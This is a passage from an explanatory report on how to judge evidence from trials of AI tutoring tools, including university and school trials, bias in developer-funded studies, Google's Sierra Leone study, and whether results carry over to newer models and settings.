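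These trials tested AI tutoring when someone made sure that it took place, whereas the trials in Tennessee and in Robinson and colleagues' two districts tested what happens when a school makes a tutor available and leaves most of the initiative to pupils. A vendor can quote results from the first kind of trial while selling a product that relies mostly on pupils' own initiative.

### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

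Before offering an AI study assistant to all 40,000 of its students, the University of Maryland asked its researchers to test it, and the result was alarming. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their course websites in autumn 2025. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor selected. The 30 instructors taught 2,379 undergraduates in subjects from English to biology.

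In courses where the researchers could compare sections, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant. Participation in quizzes, discussions and other activities on the course website was also lower, by 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university as for other students.

These effects would be enormous for any educational programme. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026), an education professor, uses figures from the original paper to argue that they are too large to believe. Only about 15% of the students offered the assistant ever used it, and about 40% of those had a single session. In most courses, students hardly used it at all. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutoring mode, which guides students towards an answer.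 The rest left it in a mode that just answers questions.

Suppose the assistant harmed only the students who used it. The paper's estimated loss across all the courses was 0.27 SD. Dividing the two estimates by 0.15 gives a loss of between 1.8 and 2.5 SD for each user. A loss of 1.8 SD would move a median student to about the 4th percentile, and a loss of 2.5 SD to below the 1st. The same calculation for participation gives 6 SD. A few visits to a chatbot could not have caused effects this large.

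If the effects are real, the assistant must also have affected students who never opened it. Liu and colleagues suggest that it displaced other learning activities. In their survey, students who used the assistant were more likely than classmates who did not to say they asked the instructor fewer questions and sent fewer emails. This might explain some harm to users, but there were too few users to account for the average effect.

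Liu and colleagues also say that readers should consider the wider AI environment. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a blog post hostile to AI in schools, relays a more specific version of this point, which is that putting an official assistant on the course website made AI use in general seem more expected or acceptable. Students might then have relied more on ChatGPT without opening the university's tool. This could affect a whole class, but it doesn't fit the homework results very well. Students who hand their homework to a chatbot usually get better marks on it, as the Turkish pupils did during practice, whereas Liu and colleagues found that homework scores stayed the same or fell.

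Chance is a serious alternative explanation because the researchers randomised 30 instructors, 15 to each group, rather than individual students. If one eighth of the variation in grades lay between instructors, the 2,379 students would provide about as much information as 220 students randomised individually, and a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about ±0.26 SD. Comparing similar courses can narrow that margin, but restricting the analysis to sections of the same course leaves fewer instructors. A few strict markers in one group could considerably affect the comparison of grades. Instructors could also affect participation, which may depend on how many quizzes and discussions they set up online.

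Liu and colleagues do not appear to have replied to Bartanen publicly. A conference version of their paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, was circulating by early December. Its title emphasizes access to the tutor, and its abstract adds the estimate for all courses, now a loss of 0.29 SD, which is significant only at the looser 10% level.

The trial is therefore weak evidence that the assistant harmed anyone. It is better evidence against a large benefit, because an estimate of −0.29 SD at that level of significance makes a true gain above about 0.06 SD unlikely. The most reliable finding is the low use, which is reason enough to hesitate before buying the same tool for 40,000 students.

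### Four questions to ask of any trial

Bartanen's objections apply to encouraging results as well as disappointing ones. A reader who raised them only against the disappointing ones would end up with too favourable a view of AI tutors. Before relying on any result, a deployer can ask four questions.

1. Who used the AI, and how much, counting everyone who was offered it?
2. By what route could it have had this effect? If the effect on each user would have to be implausibly large, either something else changed for the whole group or chance produced much of the result.
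3. How many independent units did the researchers randomise? If they randomised instructors, classes or schools, that number matters more than the number of students.
4. Which sample does the headline come from? An estimate for one year, one set of courses or one type of student needs to be read beside the estimate for everyone, and the researchers should have planned any exclusions in advance.

A trial can fall short on one of these and still be useful. For example, students in the Tennessee trial made little use of the tutor, but the trial still gives a reasonable estimate for the whole package, because practice on Khan Academy could plausibly produce a gain of 0.06 SD.

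### Higher exam scores at 19 universities

The best recent result for AI in higher education comes from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026). The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics, data analysis and supply chain management, and ran for three semesters, from spring 2025 to spring 2026.

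Each instructor designed AI tools for their own class, with technical help from the researchers. Some built coaches that questioned students about their reasoning, or tutors that set practice problems before an exam. Others had students interview simulated managers. The researchers randomly chose which classes would introduce their tools immediately and which would wait a term. They measured learning with exams that students took without AI, typically on paper and under supervision.

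They then compared how much each group of classes had changed from its past results. If a class that usually averages 70 marks averages 75 with AI, and a class that usually averages 60 averages 62 without it, the estimated benefit is 5 − 2 = 3 marks, not the 13 marks between their final averages. This method removes the effect of lasting differences between instructors, such as strict marking, so it guards better against the problem at Maryland than comparing final grades alone.

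In an analysis of individual students' data, exam scores rose by 0.32 SD more in the classes with AI (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). An analysis of class averages gave 0.26 SD (interval 0.02 to 0.51). Both intervals exclude zero, but they are wide enough to include both barely worthwhile and remarkably large effects.

It is harder to judge how much students used the tools than it was at Maryland. About half of the 25 instructors who introduced AI described uneven use, and one said that some students used it a lot and the rest only once. If half of the students used the tools and nobody else benefited, the users would have gained 0.64 SD on average. Li and colleagues cite an average gain of 0.47 SD from active learning, in which undergraduates solve problems in class instead of listening to lectures, so a gain of 0.64 SD would be unusually large.

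More plausibly, part of the improvement might have come from redesigning the courses rather than from the AI. These instructors rethought what their students needed, and many tied the AI to classroom activities or exam practice. An instructor who spends weeks designing practice problems and simulations may well improve the course for everyone, even without AI. To separate the two effects, researchers could give a comparison group of instructors the same time and support to redesign their courses without AI.

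Li and colleagues randomised 55 classes, but their estimates for learning use 44 class-terms (one class in one term) from the experiment and 67 from earlier terms for comparison. They excluded classes in which the instructor, curriculum or assessments changed substantially, as well as those that allowed AI in exams. They had planned the exclusions for course changes in advance, so they could not choose those to suit the result. But exclusions after randomisation can still upset the balance between groups. If introducing AI led some instructors to rewrite their exams, those classes would drop out of the AI group while similar classes stayed in the comparison group, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

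Li and colleagues think the tools worked because instructors designed them, whereas earlier trials imposed one tool on everyone. That is reasonable, but the trial could not test it because no group used a centrally designed tool. At Maryland, instructors could also choose the assistant's materials and turn on its tutoring mode, but few turned it on. The effort instructors put in may matter more than the freedom they have. If so, a university that buys the software without giving instructors time and technical help shouldn't expect the same result.

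Student opinion would have been a poor guide here too. In a survey of the classes with AI, students who said it had improved their experience outnumbered those who said it had worsened it by 16 to 1. Yet the classes' official course evaluations did not improve, and the estimated effect on them was slightly negative.

### Encouragement and guidance in Chile

Most universities can no longer choose whether their students have AI, because the students already use it. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) tested two things a university can still change: whether students use a particular tool, and how they use it. He built a version of ChatGPT for an econometrics course at Adolfo Ibáñez University in Chile, using lecture notes, problem sets and past exams from ten semesters. Every student on the course could use it.

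Before the midterm exam, a randomly chosen third of the students received three messages that introduced the tool, gave an example of how to revise with it, and reminded them to try it. The messages raised the share who said they had used it by 11 percentage points but had no detectable effect on exam results.

Before the final exam, Gallegos randomised the students again, and about half received emails with advice on how to learn with the tool. The advice was to treat it as a tutor, work through problems step by step and check its answers. The emails also included prompts for generating practice questions. Students who received them scored 0.21 SD higher on the final exam and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass.

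The midterm result can't rule out a benefit from getting students to use AI, as opposed to teaching them to use it well. Even if every student who started using the tool because of the messages had gained a large 0.50 SD, the average across everyone who received them would have risen by only about 0.06 SD. With 303 students in the analysis, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about ±0.24 SD, so the trial could easily have missed an effect that small.

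The result for guidance is more informative but also hard to explain. The emails raised the share of students who said they used the tool like a tutor by only 10 percentage points. If the whole gain came from those students, each would have improved by about 2 SD, which is as hard to believe as the harm at Maryland. Other explanations are easier to imagine here. The advice could have helped students who already used the tool as a tutor, and students could have used the prompts in any other chatbot. The emails may also have simply led students to do more practice questions. Because use was self-reported, it is unclear from the data which of these happened.

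The estimate is also imprecise, at 0.21 SD from 289 students. A simple comparison with that many students has a margin of error of about ±0.23 SD, though adjusting for their characteristics may narrow it. The gain was concentrated in questions that required written reasoning, with no detectable effect on multiple-choice questions. Practice at explaining steps would be expected to produce this pattern, but chance can also produce such patterns in a small trial.

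Even so, sending three emails costs almost nothing, and a university could repeat the test with its own students. Nobody would have to give up AI, because the test compares two ways of using it. A useful repeat would send the other half of the students equally detailed advice on practising without AI, and would record how much both groups practised.

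## Correcting for who paid for the study

Studies that a product's maker runs or pays for tend to report larger benefits than independent studies do. This developer effect could inflate several of the most encouraging results for AI tutors, including those from Medly and Google. Company research is still useful evidence, so a deployer has to estimate how much to discount it rather than ignore it.

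### How large the developer effect is

The main estimate for education comes from *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020), which uses data from the What Works Clearinghouse. It counts a study as a developer's if the programme's inventors, sellers or their employees took part in the research, or if the company hired someone else to do it. According to the Hechinger Report, a 2019 draft covered 73 developer studies and 96 independent ones in reading and maths.

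When both kinds of study had tested the same programme, the average effect was 1.7 times as large in the developer studies. A programme with an effect of 0.10 SD in independent studies would typically have an effect of 0.17 SD in its developer's. Comparing studies of the same programme matters because developers might otherwise get larger effects just because their products are better. Wolf and colleagues also adjusted for other features of the studies and programmes, including, in the draft, the pupils' age, the size of the study and the type of programme, since tutoring usually has larger effects than a whole-class curriculum.

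The ratio is only a rough guide. In the draft, just 18 programmes had studies of both kinds, and the gap for those programmes was 80%, not 70%. All the studies also predate AI chatbots.

Newer work on AI deals mostly with publication bias, which arises when disappointing results are less likely to be published, whoever paid for them. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* reanalysed 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool other studies' results. Correcting for publication bias cut the average effect to 0.196 SD, about a third of its original size. The corrected average is still a poor guide to any particular product, because the likely range for a new study ran from −1.5 to 1.9 SD. Pooled results can also be unreliable for other reasons. Springer Nature retracted a 2025 article on ChatGPT's effect on students because of concerns about its integrity,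 according to the National Education Policy Center's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*.

### Where the extra benefit comes from

Unpublished failures are probably part of the explanation. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing findings more often than independent researchers, whose funders usually expect a report whatever the result. Wolf told The Hechinger Report that developers may "brand a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away." *A Framework for Learning from Null Results* makes a similar point about the What Works Clearinghouse, whose collection probably lacks many studies of failed programmes.

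Even mild selection can produce a large bias. Suppose a product's true effect is 0.10 SD, and each trial's estimate has a standard error of 0.10 SD, which is how much it typically varies by chance. If the company runs two such trials and publishes only the one with the higher estimate, the published figure will average about 0.16 SD. Nothing in the published trial would look wrong, so a reader can find the problem only by searching trial registries for studies that started and never reported, or by asking the company.

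Researchers also choose which outcomes to report and which pupils to count. A company can emphasise the one test that improved, or use its own test, which usually shows a larger effect. A reader can look for differences between the outcomes in the registered plan and those in the report. Timothy Shanahan, a reading specialist, described a study that excluded struggling pupils who didn't finish the programme but kept similar pupils in the comparison group. A reader can spot such exclusions by comparing the number of pupils assigned to each group with the number analysed.

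Developers may also choose unusually good sites. A company knows which of its customers have enthusiastic head teachers and reliable internet. Randomising classes within those schools gives a fair estimate for those schools, but other schools may do worse. A report should therefore explain how the researchers recruited schools and how many declined.

Company staff may train teachers, visit classrooms or fix technical problems during the trial. This extra support is relatively easy to see. If the ordinary licence doesn't include it, the deployer has to add its cost to the licence price or expect a smaller benefit.

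Finally, a product looks better when the comparison group has weak teaching or outdated materials. Some reports describe the product's lessons in detail but the comparison group's only as "business as usual", which could mean a good existing programme or a class with no textbooks.

### Sponsorship in medicine

In medicine, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers on drug and device studies, found that studies sponsored by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product was effective. If 50% of other studies favoured a product, about 64% of sponsored studies would. This ratio compares how often results are favourable, while Wolf and colleagues' 1.7 compares the size of effects, so the higher figure doesn't show that the bias is worse in education.

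Cochrane found no difference between the sponsored studies and the others in how well they randomised patients or followed them up, and the sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who received the treatment. A deployer therefore can't assume that a high quality rating corrects for sponsorship. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often, which is a good reason to read the results tables before the summary.

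More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. Successful trials probably attract more citations, so both figures likely overstate the success rate of industry trials in general. The researchers classed the data as available to others in only 5 of the 409 trials.

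### The case for developers' studies

Developers paid for 43% of the studies in Wolf's draft. For a new product, the developer's trials may be the only ones, because nobody else has much reason to pay for one.

The larger effects in developers' own studies may also be partly real. Sherman and Strang (2009), in *Testing for Analysts’ Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, discuss two explanations. Under the "high fidelity" explanation, developers get better results because they make sure that people carry out the programme properly. Under the "cynical" one, they analyse the results in their own favour. Comparing studies of the same programme can't fully separate the two, but a school that will use the product without the developer's help should expect a smaller benefit under either.

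Independent evaluators can be biased too, perhaps because they expect a negative result to attract more attention. Sherman and Strang cite a 1974 experiment on police patrols in Kansas City. It covered only 15 patrol areas, so even substantial changes in robbery were not statistically significant. The independent evaluators concluded that patrols made no difference, which Sherman and Strang believe misled researchers for almost two decades.

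Sherman and Strang also point to 12 trials of restorative justice, in which offenders and victims take part in resolving the crime. Independent evaluators analysed eight of the trials and found more benefit than the developers found in the other four. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Sherman and Strang were the developers, and Sherman had suggested one of the favourable analyses to the independent evaluator. The example does show that independence is often a matter of degree.

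A developer can make its research more credible by giving up control of it before anyone knows the results. Boston University's *Evidence-Based AI in Learning (EVAL) Industry Collaborative* offers trials in which companies provide technical support but have no role in the design, analysis or publication. The university is bound to publish every result. The collaborative still needs companies to volunteer, so it isn't free of commercial pressure, but a participating company can't keep a bad result from being published. Preregistration is a weaker protection because it helps outsiders notice a missing result but doesn't force anyone to publish it.

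### Google's trial in Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) is one of the best recent company studies. It tested Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that prompts students with questions instead of just giving answers. The trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 maths classes at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the classes to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly maths lessons. In those lessons, each pair of students shared a tablet or computer. The other classes had their usual lessons.

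After eight weeks of lessons in late 2025, students in the Guided Learning classes scored 0.258 SD higher (95% interval 0.027 to 0.488). That would move a median student to about the 60th percentile. Sixty-nine percent of the students reached the 12 hours of use the researchers had asked for.

The trial had several good safeguards:

- An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests, and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Half of the questions covered the term's topics, and the rest covered broader or earlier material.
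- Fab AI's staff registered the trial in September 2025, before it began, as Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2025), in *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, record.
- The main analysis compared students according to the class's assignment, however much they used Gemini.
- Teachers in both groups received the same training before they knew which classes would use it.

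These safeguards make it hard to dismiss the result as a marketing exercise, but Google still had considerable control. A Google researcher led the writing of the report, although a partner organisation, Fab AI, led the impact evaluation. Google's charitable arm and the Gates Foundation supported the work. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), the data are not available to the public or on request, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Google also has a commercial interest in the result. In November 2026, it announced it was bringing Guided Learning to its search engine and to Google Classroom (Phillips, 2026, *Designing responsible AI for learning*).

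The main estimate covers only the 1,423 students who took both the first and the final test. Among students tested at the start, 93.3% of those in the Guided Learning classes took the final test, compared with 90.7% of the others. According to the registry entry, dropout was unrelated to group, but Google and Fab AI's own analysis found a small, statistically significant difference. This difference can't explain the whole result, because even if the extra students who stayed were all top scorers, removing them would lower the estimate by only about 0.07 SD.

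The size of the estimated effect also depends on the method of analysis. A simple comparison of everyone who took the final test gave 0.216 SD, which was not statistically significant. Adjusting for earlier scores gave the headline figure of 0.258, and comparing the two groups' progress gave 0.317. Adjustment is sensible because the Guided Learning classes started with lower maths scores. All three estimates are positive, but the evidence is less precise than the headline figure's three decimal places suggest.

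Results also differed greatly between grades, with an estimated effect of 0.35 SD in grade 8 and −0.08 SD in grade 7. The small loss in grade 7 was statistically significant, but that grade had only 16 classes, so the estimate may be less precise than it appears. The researchers had planned to analyse each grade separately but used one combined model instead, a change they disclosed. They also dropped planned analyses of separate maths topics because the test had too few questions on each. The trial gives little support for using Guided Learning in grade 7, which readers could easily miss because the grade results are in an appendix.

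Students who started with stronger maths skills gained more. The estimates imply a benefit of about 0.45 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation above average, but only about 0.06 for a student who started one below. A school buying the tool to help its weakest students should therefore not rely on the average effect.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the AI, because the other classes did not get the devices. The Guided Learning classes also worked in pairs and followed a set lesson structure, and their teachers prepared questions in advance. Each school had a full-time field monitor who charged the devices and helped with technical problems. Good maths software without AI might have produced some of the same gain under these conditions. Google also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks of the trial, so the estimate covers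 both models.

Google's publicity was more confident than its technical report. The researchers wrote that they would wait for more evidence before interpreting the results extensively. Google's blog post *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* presented the trial as one of two studies showing a "positive profound effect". *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) equated the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That conversion assumes students in poorer countries normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year. The same gain would be less than one year's progress by the rough US figure of 0.3 SD a year for maths at this age.

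### Two possible corrections

The simplest correction is to divide Google's estimate by Wolf and colleagues' ratio, which gives 0.258 ÷ 1.7 = 0.15 SD. This assumes that the trial has the same proportional bias as the average developer study in their sample. The outside test-maker and preregistration probably reduce the bias, so the correction may be too harsh. But the field monitors and the comparison with classes that had no devices could make the trial's benefit larger than what an ordinary buyer would get.

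Division also works badly when luck produced the whole result. If a company ran several trials of a useless product and published only one, with an estimate of 0.20 SD, dividing by 1.7 would still leave 0.12 SD when the true effect is zero.

A second correction deals with chance by combining the trial with what earlier trials would lead a deployer to expect. Half the width of Google's interval is about 0.231, and dividing by 1.96 gives a standard error of about 0.118 SD. Suppose the starting expectation is 0.06 SD, the average from large trials of earlier programmes, and that true effects vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.10 SD. The weight on the new trial is then

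0.10² ÷ (0.10² + 0.118²) ≈ 0.42.

The starting expectation gets the remaining weight of 0.58. The combined estimate is 0.42 × 0.258 + 0.58 × 0.06, or about 0.14 SD. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.29 SD, so a modest benefit is likely but a negligible one is possible.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Starting expectation (SD) | Assumed spread of true effects (SD) | Combined estimate (SD) |
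|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

A higher starting expectation is reasonable in a low-income country. The 0.06 SD average comes from English and US schools, where the comparison pupils usually had trained teachers and adequate materials. In Sierra Leone, qualified teachers are scarce, and the comparison students' average score barely changed during the trial. A product can add more when ordinary lessons achieve little. But the laptops in Peru show that a poorer country doesn't guarantee a large effect. Evans and Yuan (2020), in *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies*, also found that effects were larger and more variable in small studies than in large ones, so an expectation based on small pilots would be too high.

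Even effect sizes reported in standard deviations (SD) may not be comparable. *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* examined 197 studies of early reading in low- and middle-income countries and found that reading one extra word per minute corresponded to anything from 0.03 to 0.55 SD. A gain of 0.258 SD in Port Loko, the district where Google ran its trial, may therefore represent a larger or smaller improvement in maths than the same figure in Tennessee.

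The two corrections give similar answers by coincidence, since one deals with bias and the other with chance. A deployer worried about both could lower the estimate to 0.15 SD, leave its standard error at 0.118, and combine it with the starting expectation of 0.06 SD, which gives about 0.10 SD. This may be too low, because Wolf and colleagues' ratio already reflects some lucky results that developers chose to publish. A school similar to those in the trial might sensibly plan for 0.10 to 0.20 SD, and one that can't provide the same support might plan for less.

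### When a discount is not enough

These corrections make sense only for a study with a fair comparison. In *How the AI Tutor Drives Student Success*, the textbook publisher Macmillan Learning studied the AI tutor in its own homework platform during the 2024–25 academic year. The study covers 1,231 college students in 69 courses, who could all use the tutor as much or as little as they liked.

Students who messaged the tutor on between a quarter and three-quarters of their homework questions scored about 5.5 percentage points (about 0.35 SD) higher on exams than students who sent no messages. The heaviest users scored 1.7 points higher than students who sent none, which was not statistically significant. Macmillan Learning calls the middle range a "sweet spot" and recommends that students use the tutor this much.

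Students who use a tutor regularly but not constantly may simply be conscientious students who understand most of the material, while the heaviest users may be struggling. The researchers adjusted for high school grades, homework performance and background, but the wellness trial showed how much bias can remain after such adjustments. The researchers also describe students as their own comparison. That could work for homework, where the same student used the tutor on some assignments and not others, but it can't work for exams because each student has only one average exam score.

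The researchers acknowledge that students were not randomly assigned and that stronger claims about cause need experiments. But they also write that messaging the tutor "directly impacts" exam grades, and they rate their own study ESSA Tier 2. Evidence for ESSA has a rule against "dose" comparisons that would exclude a similar study of a school programme.

Dividing 0.35 by 1.7 gives 0.21 SD, but that figure would be meaningless because the whole difference could come from which students chose to use the tutor. No standard discount can correct for that. Macmillan Learning says it has planned studies with random assignment, and a college considering the tutor should ask for the results of those studies.

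### What to ask the vendor to disclose

One missing trial can change a decision. If Google had run a second trial of the same size in similar schools and found no effect, the average of the two would be 0.129 SD. Combining that average with the starting expectation would give 0.10 SD instead of 0.14. Ghahramani writes that Google is running more trials in other countries and will publish their results, so outsiders can check whether it publishes them.

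Before relying on a vendor's study, a deployer should ask for the following in writing:

- Every trial of the product that the company has started or paid for, including pilots, abandoned trials and those still in progress, with registry entries and any results.
- The names of those who paid for the study, designed it, analysed the data and wrote the report. The vendor should also disclose the evaluator's other paid work for the company and whether the company could delay or block publication.
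- The original analysis plan with its date, results for every planned outcome, and an explanation of any changes.
- The number of schools or instructors that the researchers approached, how many agreed, and how many were already customers.
- The number of people in each group whom the researchers assigned, tested and analysed, with reasons for any exclusions.
- The tests themselves, or a detailed description of them, and the names of those who wrote and marked them.
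- All training, staff and equipment that the company or its partners provided, what these would cost an ordinary customer, and what the comparison group had instead.
- Anonymised data and analysis code that an independent researcher can check, or the reason for withholding them.

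## Whether a result carries over to a new model and a new setting

Even a fair, independent trial evaluates a product only as it was at the time, and AI products change quickly. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 and version 3.8 by September. *StudentBench* reports that the model's score on a benchmark of computer tasks rose from 76% to 89% over those four months, about the length of a school term.

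Trials are much slower than model updates. The Turkish pupils used GPT-4 in autumn 2023, and the journal article about them appeared in 2025. The Tennessee trial of Khanmigo ran for two school years. A deployer has to judge which changes matter, because discarding the evidence after every update would leave AI products with none, and never discarding it would let a vendor advertise one old trial forever.

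### Which changes reopen the question

In their report on the Medly trial, Harrison and colleagues suggest sorting a product's features by how fast they change. The model and the interface may change every few weeks. Teaching functions, such as hints or adaptive practice, tend to last longer, and the broad aim of getting pupils to reason through problems lasts longest. Evidence can then build up across versions if each study records which version it tested and how teachers used it.

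This is sensible, but a vendor could apply it too broadly, because nearly every tutor aims to help pupils reason. Both Turkish chatbots helped with maths practice and ran on the same model, but only the one without safeguards lowered exam scores.

A stricter test is whether the change affects what students do for themselves, how much they use the tool, or what they would do without it. A change in any of these could turn a benefit into a harm, so whether the tool helps students is an open question again. Other changes probably just make the effect somewhat larger or smaller.

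| What changes | Probably shifts the estimate | Reopens the question |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It makes fewer mistakes but gives the same kind of help | It gives away answers that the old model withheld |
| Prompts | The tutor has a friendlier tone | The tutor gives full solutions instead of hints |
| Interface | The page has a new layout | Pupils get a button that reveals the answer |
| Teacher's role | A different teacher follows the same plan | Pupils work alone instead of under supervision |
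| Users | Similar pupils in the next district | Much younger pupils, or pupils working in another language |
| Comparator | A new edition of the same textbook | Pupils who now have a free chatbot at home |

The comparator can change without anyone touching the product. A tutor that beat textbooks in 2023 may have to beat ChatGPT in 2026.

A better model alone can sometimes reverse a result. METR's first study found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, but METR's later figures suggest that newer tools speed them up. An employer that still relied on the first study would probably be wrong to expect a slowdown.

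Model upgrades may matter less for learning than for work. When AI does part of a programmer's job, a more capable model improves the work directly. A student who will take an exam without AI still has to do the thinking while studying, and a more capable model might even take over more of it.

Deployers can easily check for some of the worst changes. A school could keep 50 typical pupil messages, including several that ask for the answer, and send them to the tutor after each major update. If the old version gave the answer away twice and the new one does so 20 times, the trial of the old version is no longer a good guide. This check takes an afternoon, but it can't show whether anyone learns. The school also needs to know when the tutor is updated, so the contract should require the vendor to announce updates.

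### What randomisation does and does not establish

Trial results also have to carry over to new people and places. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) accept that a randomised trial can give strong evidence that a system improved an outcome, even if nobody understands how the model works. But they argue that the trial supports a claim about only one intervention, one outcome and one setting.

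Even a randomised trial can measure the wrong outcome. If a trial shows that AI summaries of patients' records save doctors time, it has shown a gain in efficiency, but not that the summaries are accurate or that patients are safe. A good result also depends on the people using the model. When doctors with an AI assistant make better diagnoses, part of the reason may be that they catch its errors, so the trial is weak evidence of how well the AI would work without them.

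Mukundan and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. The language models did well when researchers tested them alone, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their usual resources. Some users left out important information, and some didn't follow good advice. A new model's higher benchmark scores are therefore the wrong kind of evidence for a vendor to offer when asked about an old trial.

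To apply a result elsewhere, a deployer has to say how its setting differs from the trial's and what it expects to stay the same. In the simplest case, the mix of users differs but the effect on each type of user does not. Suppose a reading tutor raised scores by 0.20 SD among pupils at grade level and by 0.02 SD among pupils who were behind. With equal numbers of each, the trial would report 0.11 SD. A district where 80% of pupils are behind should expect

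0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.02 ≈ 0.06 SD.

The arithmetic depends on both effects carrying over from the trial to the district. Neither may carry over if the pupils in the trial had a teacher beside them and the district's pupils won't.

Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to require explicit limits on the tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions to which evidence applies. That seems right for a hospital. But a school that treated each new version as untested would have to ignore nearly all existing evidence, so the looser approach of Harrison and colleagues is more practical for a cheap practice tool.

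### Four weeks with Medly

One response to fast-changing products is to run shorter trials and repeat them. In the Medly trial, teachers ran the experiment in their own classes, and an online platform randomised the pupils and analysed the scores. Pupils spent about 30 minutes a week revising a topic they had already studied. The evaluation company WhatWorked Education ran the trial with researchers at Durham University, and Medly commissioned and paid for it.

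The estimated benefit was 0.33 SD, but 30.7% of pupils dropped out, with a higher rate in the control group. Suppose Medly's only effect on dropout was to keep some extra pupils in the study, and that these were the highest scorers in the Medly group. Removing them would lower the estimate by about 0.15 SD, to 0.18 SD. That is close to a worst case for the uneven dropout, which therefore probably doesn't explain the whole result, though it could explain a good part of it.

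The marking is another weakness. AI marked the answers, and each class's own teacher then checked the marks and could change them. There was no independent marker who didn't know which pupils had used Medly. The trial also took place in schools that already used the platform and may have been unusually keen on it.

How teachers used Medly is mostly unknown, because surveys came back from only six of the 39 teachers' trials. Four of the six used it in lessons and two set it as homework. Harrison and colleagues urge evaluators to record product versions, but their description of Medly doesn't name the language models it runs on, so a school can't tell from the study how much the product has changed since.

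The trial ended after four weeks, so it can't show whether pupils remembered more in the summer or did better in their GCSEs, the national exams they take at 16. Harrison and colleagues call the result provisional and want further trials to test whether it recurs with other pupils and later versions. The best argument for the method is that it can be repeated often. One four-week trial is weak evidence, but a vendor could run three a year and publish them all.

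Until then, a school using a later version should at least widen the margin of error. The trial's standard error was about 0.077 SD. If changes to the product and setting could plausibly move the true effect by about 0.10 SD in either direction, the combined standard error is √(0.077² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.126 SD. The interval widens from 0.18–0.48 to about 0.08–0.58 SD, before any reduction to account for Medly's funding. The 0.10 is a guess, but leaving it out would assume that the effect has not changed.

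### Comparing models by how much people learn

StudentBench tests the models directly. Handshake AI, which ran and funded it, recruited adults, most of them aged 18 to 24, over two months in summer 2026. Participants took a 27-question test of maths or verbal reasoning, spent an hour with a tutor, and then took a matching test without help. A control group spent the hour watching unrelated videos. All the AI tutors used the same prompts within each subject, so differences between them should come mainly from the models and their settings.

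Students with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than the control group, which is between one and a half and two extra questions right. Twelve tutors appeared in both subjects, with average gains that ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points. These averages don't support a ranking of the tutors, because each has a standard error of about 1.2 points. If twelve equally good tutors were measured that imprecisely, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by about 3.9 points, the same gap as in the study.

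Newer models had no clear advantage either. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, at one of its two settings, had the highest average gain, while the newer Opus 5 came third from last. This fits the idea that upgrades matter less for learning but doesn't prove it, because the margin of error on the difference between any two tutors is about 3.3 points, or 0.16 SD. One tutor could therefore be better than another by more than the typical education programme achieves.

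Expert opinion was no substitute for measuring what students learned. Tutors who compared the models' lesson plans had clear preferences, particularly for the Opus models, but students' results did not show a difference between the models.

A model's speed may matter as well as its intelligence. Typical reply times ranged from 2 to 31 seconds. In the maths sessions, students sent about five fewer messages for every ten extra seconds of waiting, and students who got more practice problems right also learned more. Both findings are only correlations, and the faster tutors did not have higher average gains overall. Still, a school whose vendor switches to a slower model should check whether students are using the tutor less.

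The evidence on whether short or long prompts work better is mixed. In a small pilot with maths questions, students gained 14.3 points with short prompts and 8.9 with long, detailed ones. In later groups, the longer prompts did better. All of these differences could be due to chance, and students weren't randomly assigned between the later groups.

For a school, the biggest limitation of StudentBench is that students took the test immediately after the session, so it can't show whether they would remember anything a month later. It also had no group that spent the hour practising alone, so some of the benefit may have come from doing questions rather than from the tutor. Participants received $50 each, and the analysis excluded 186 AI sessions in which students had hardly taken part, whereas a school can't exclude pupils who ignore its tutor.

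Even this fast study was partly out of date when it appeared in September, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had come out too late to include.

### Vendors' own product tests

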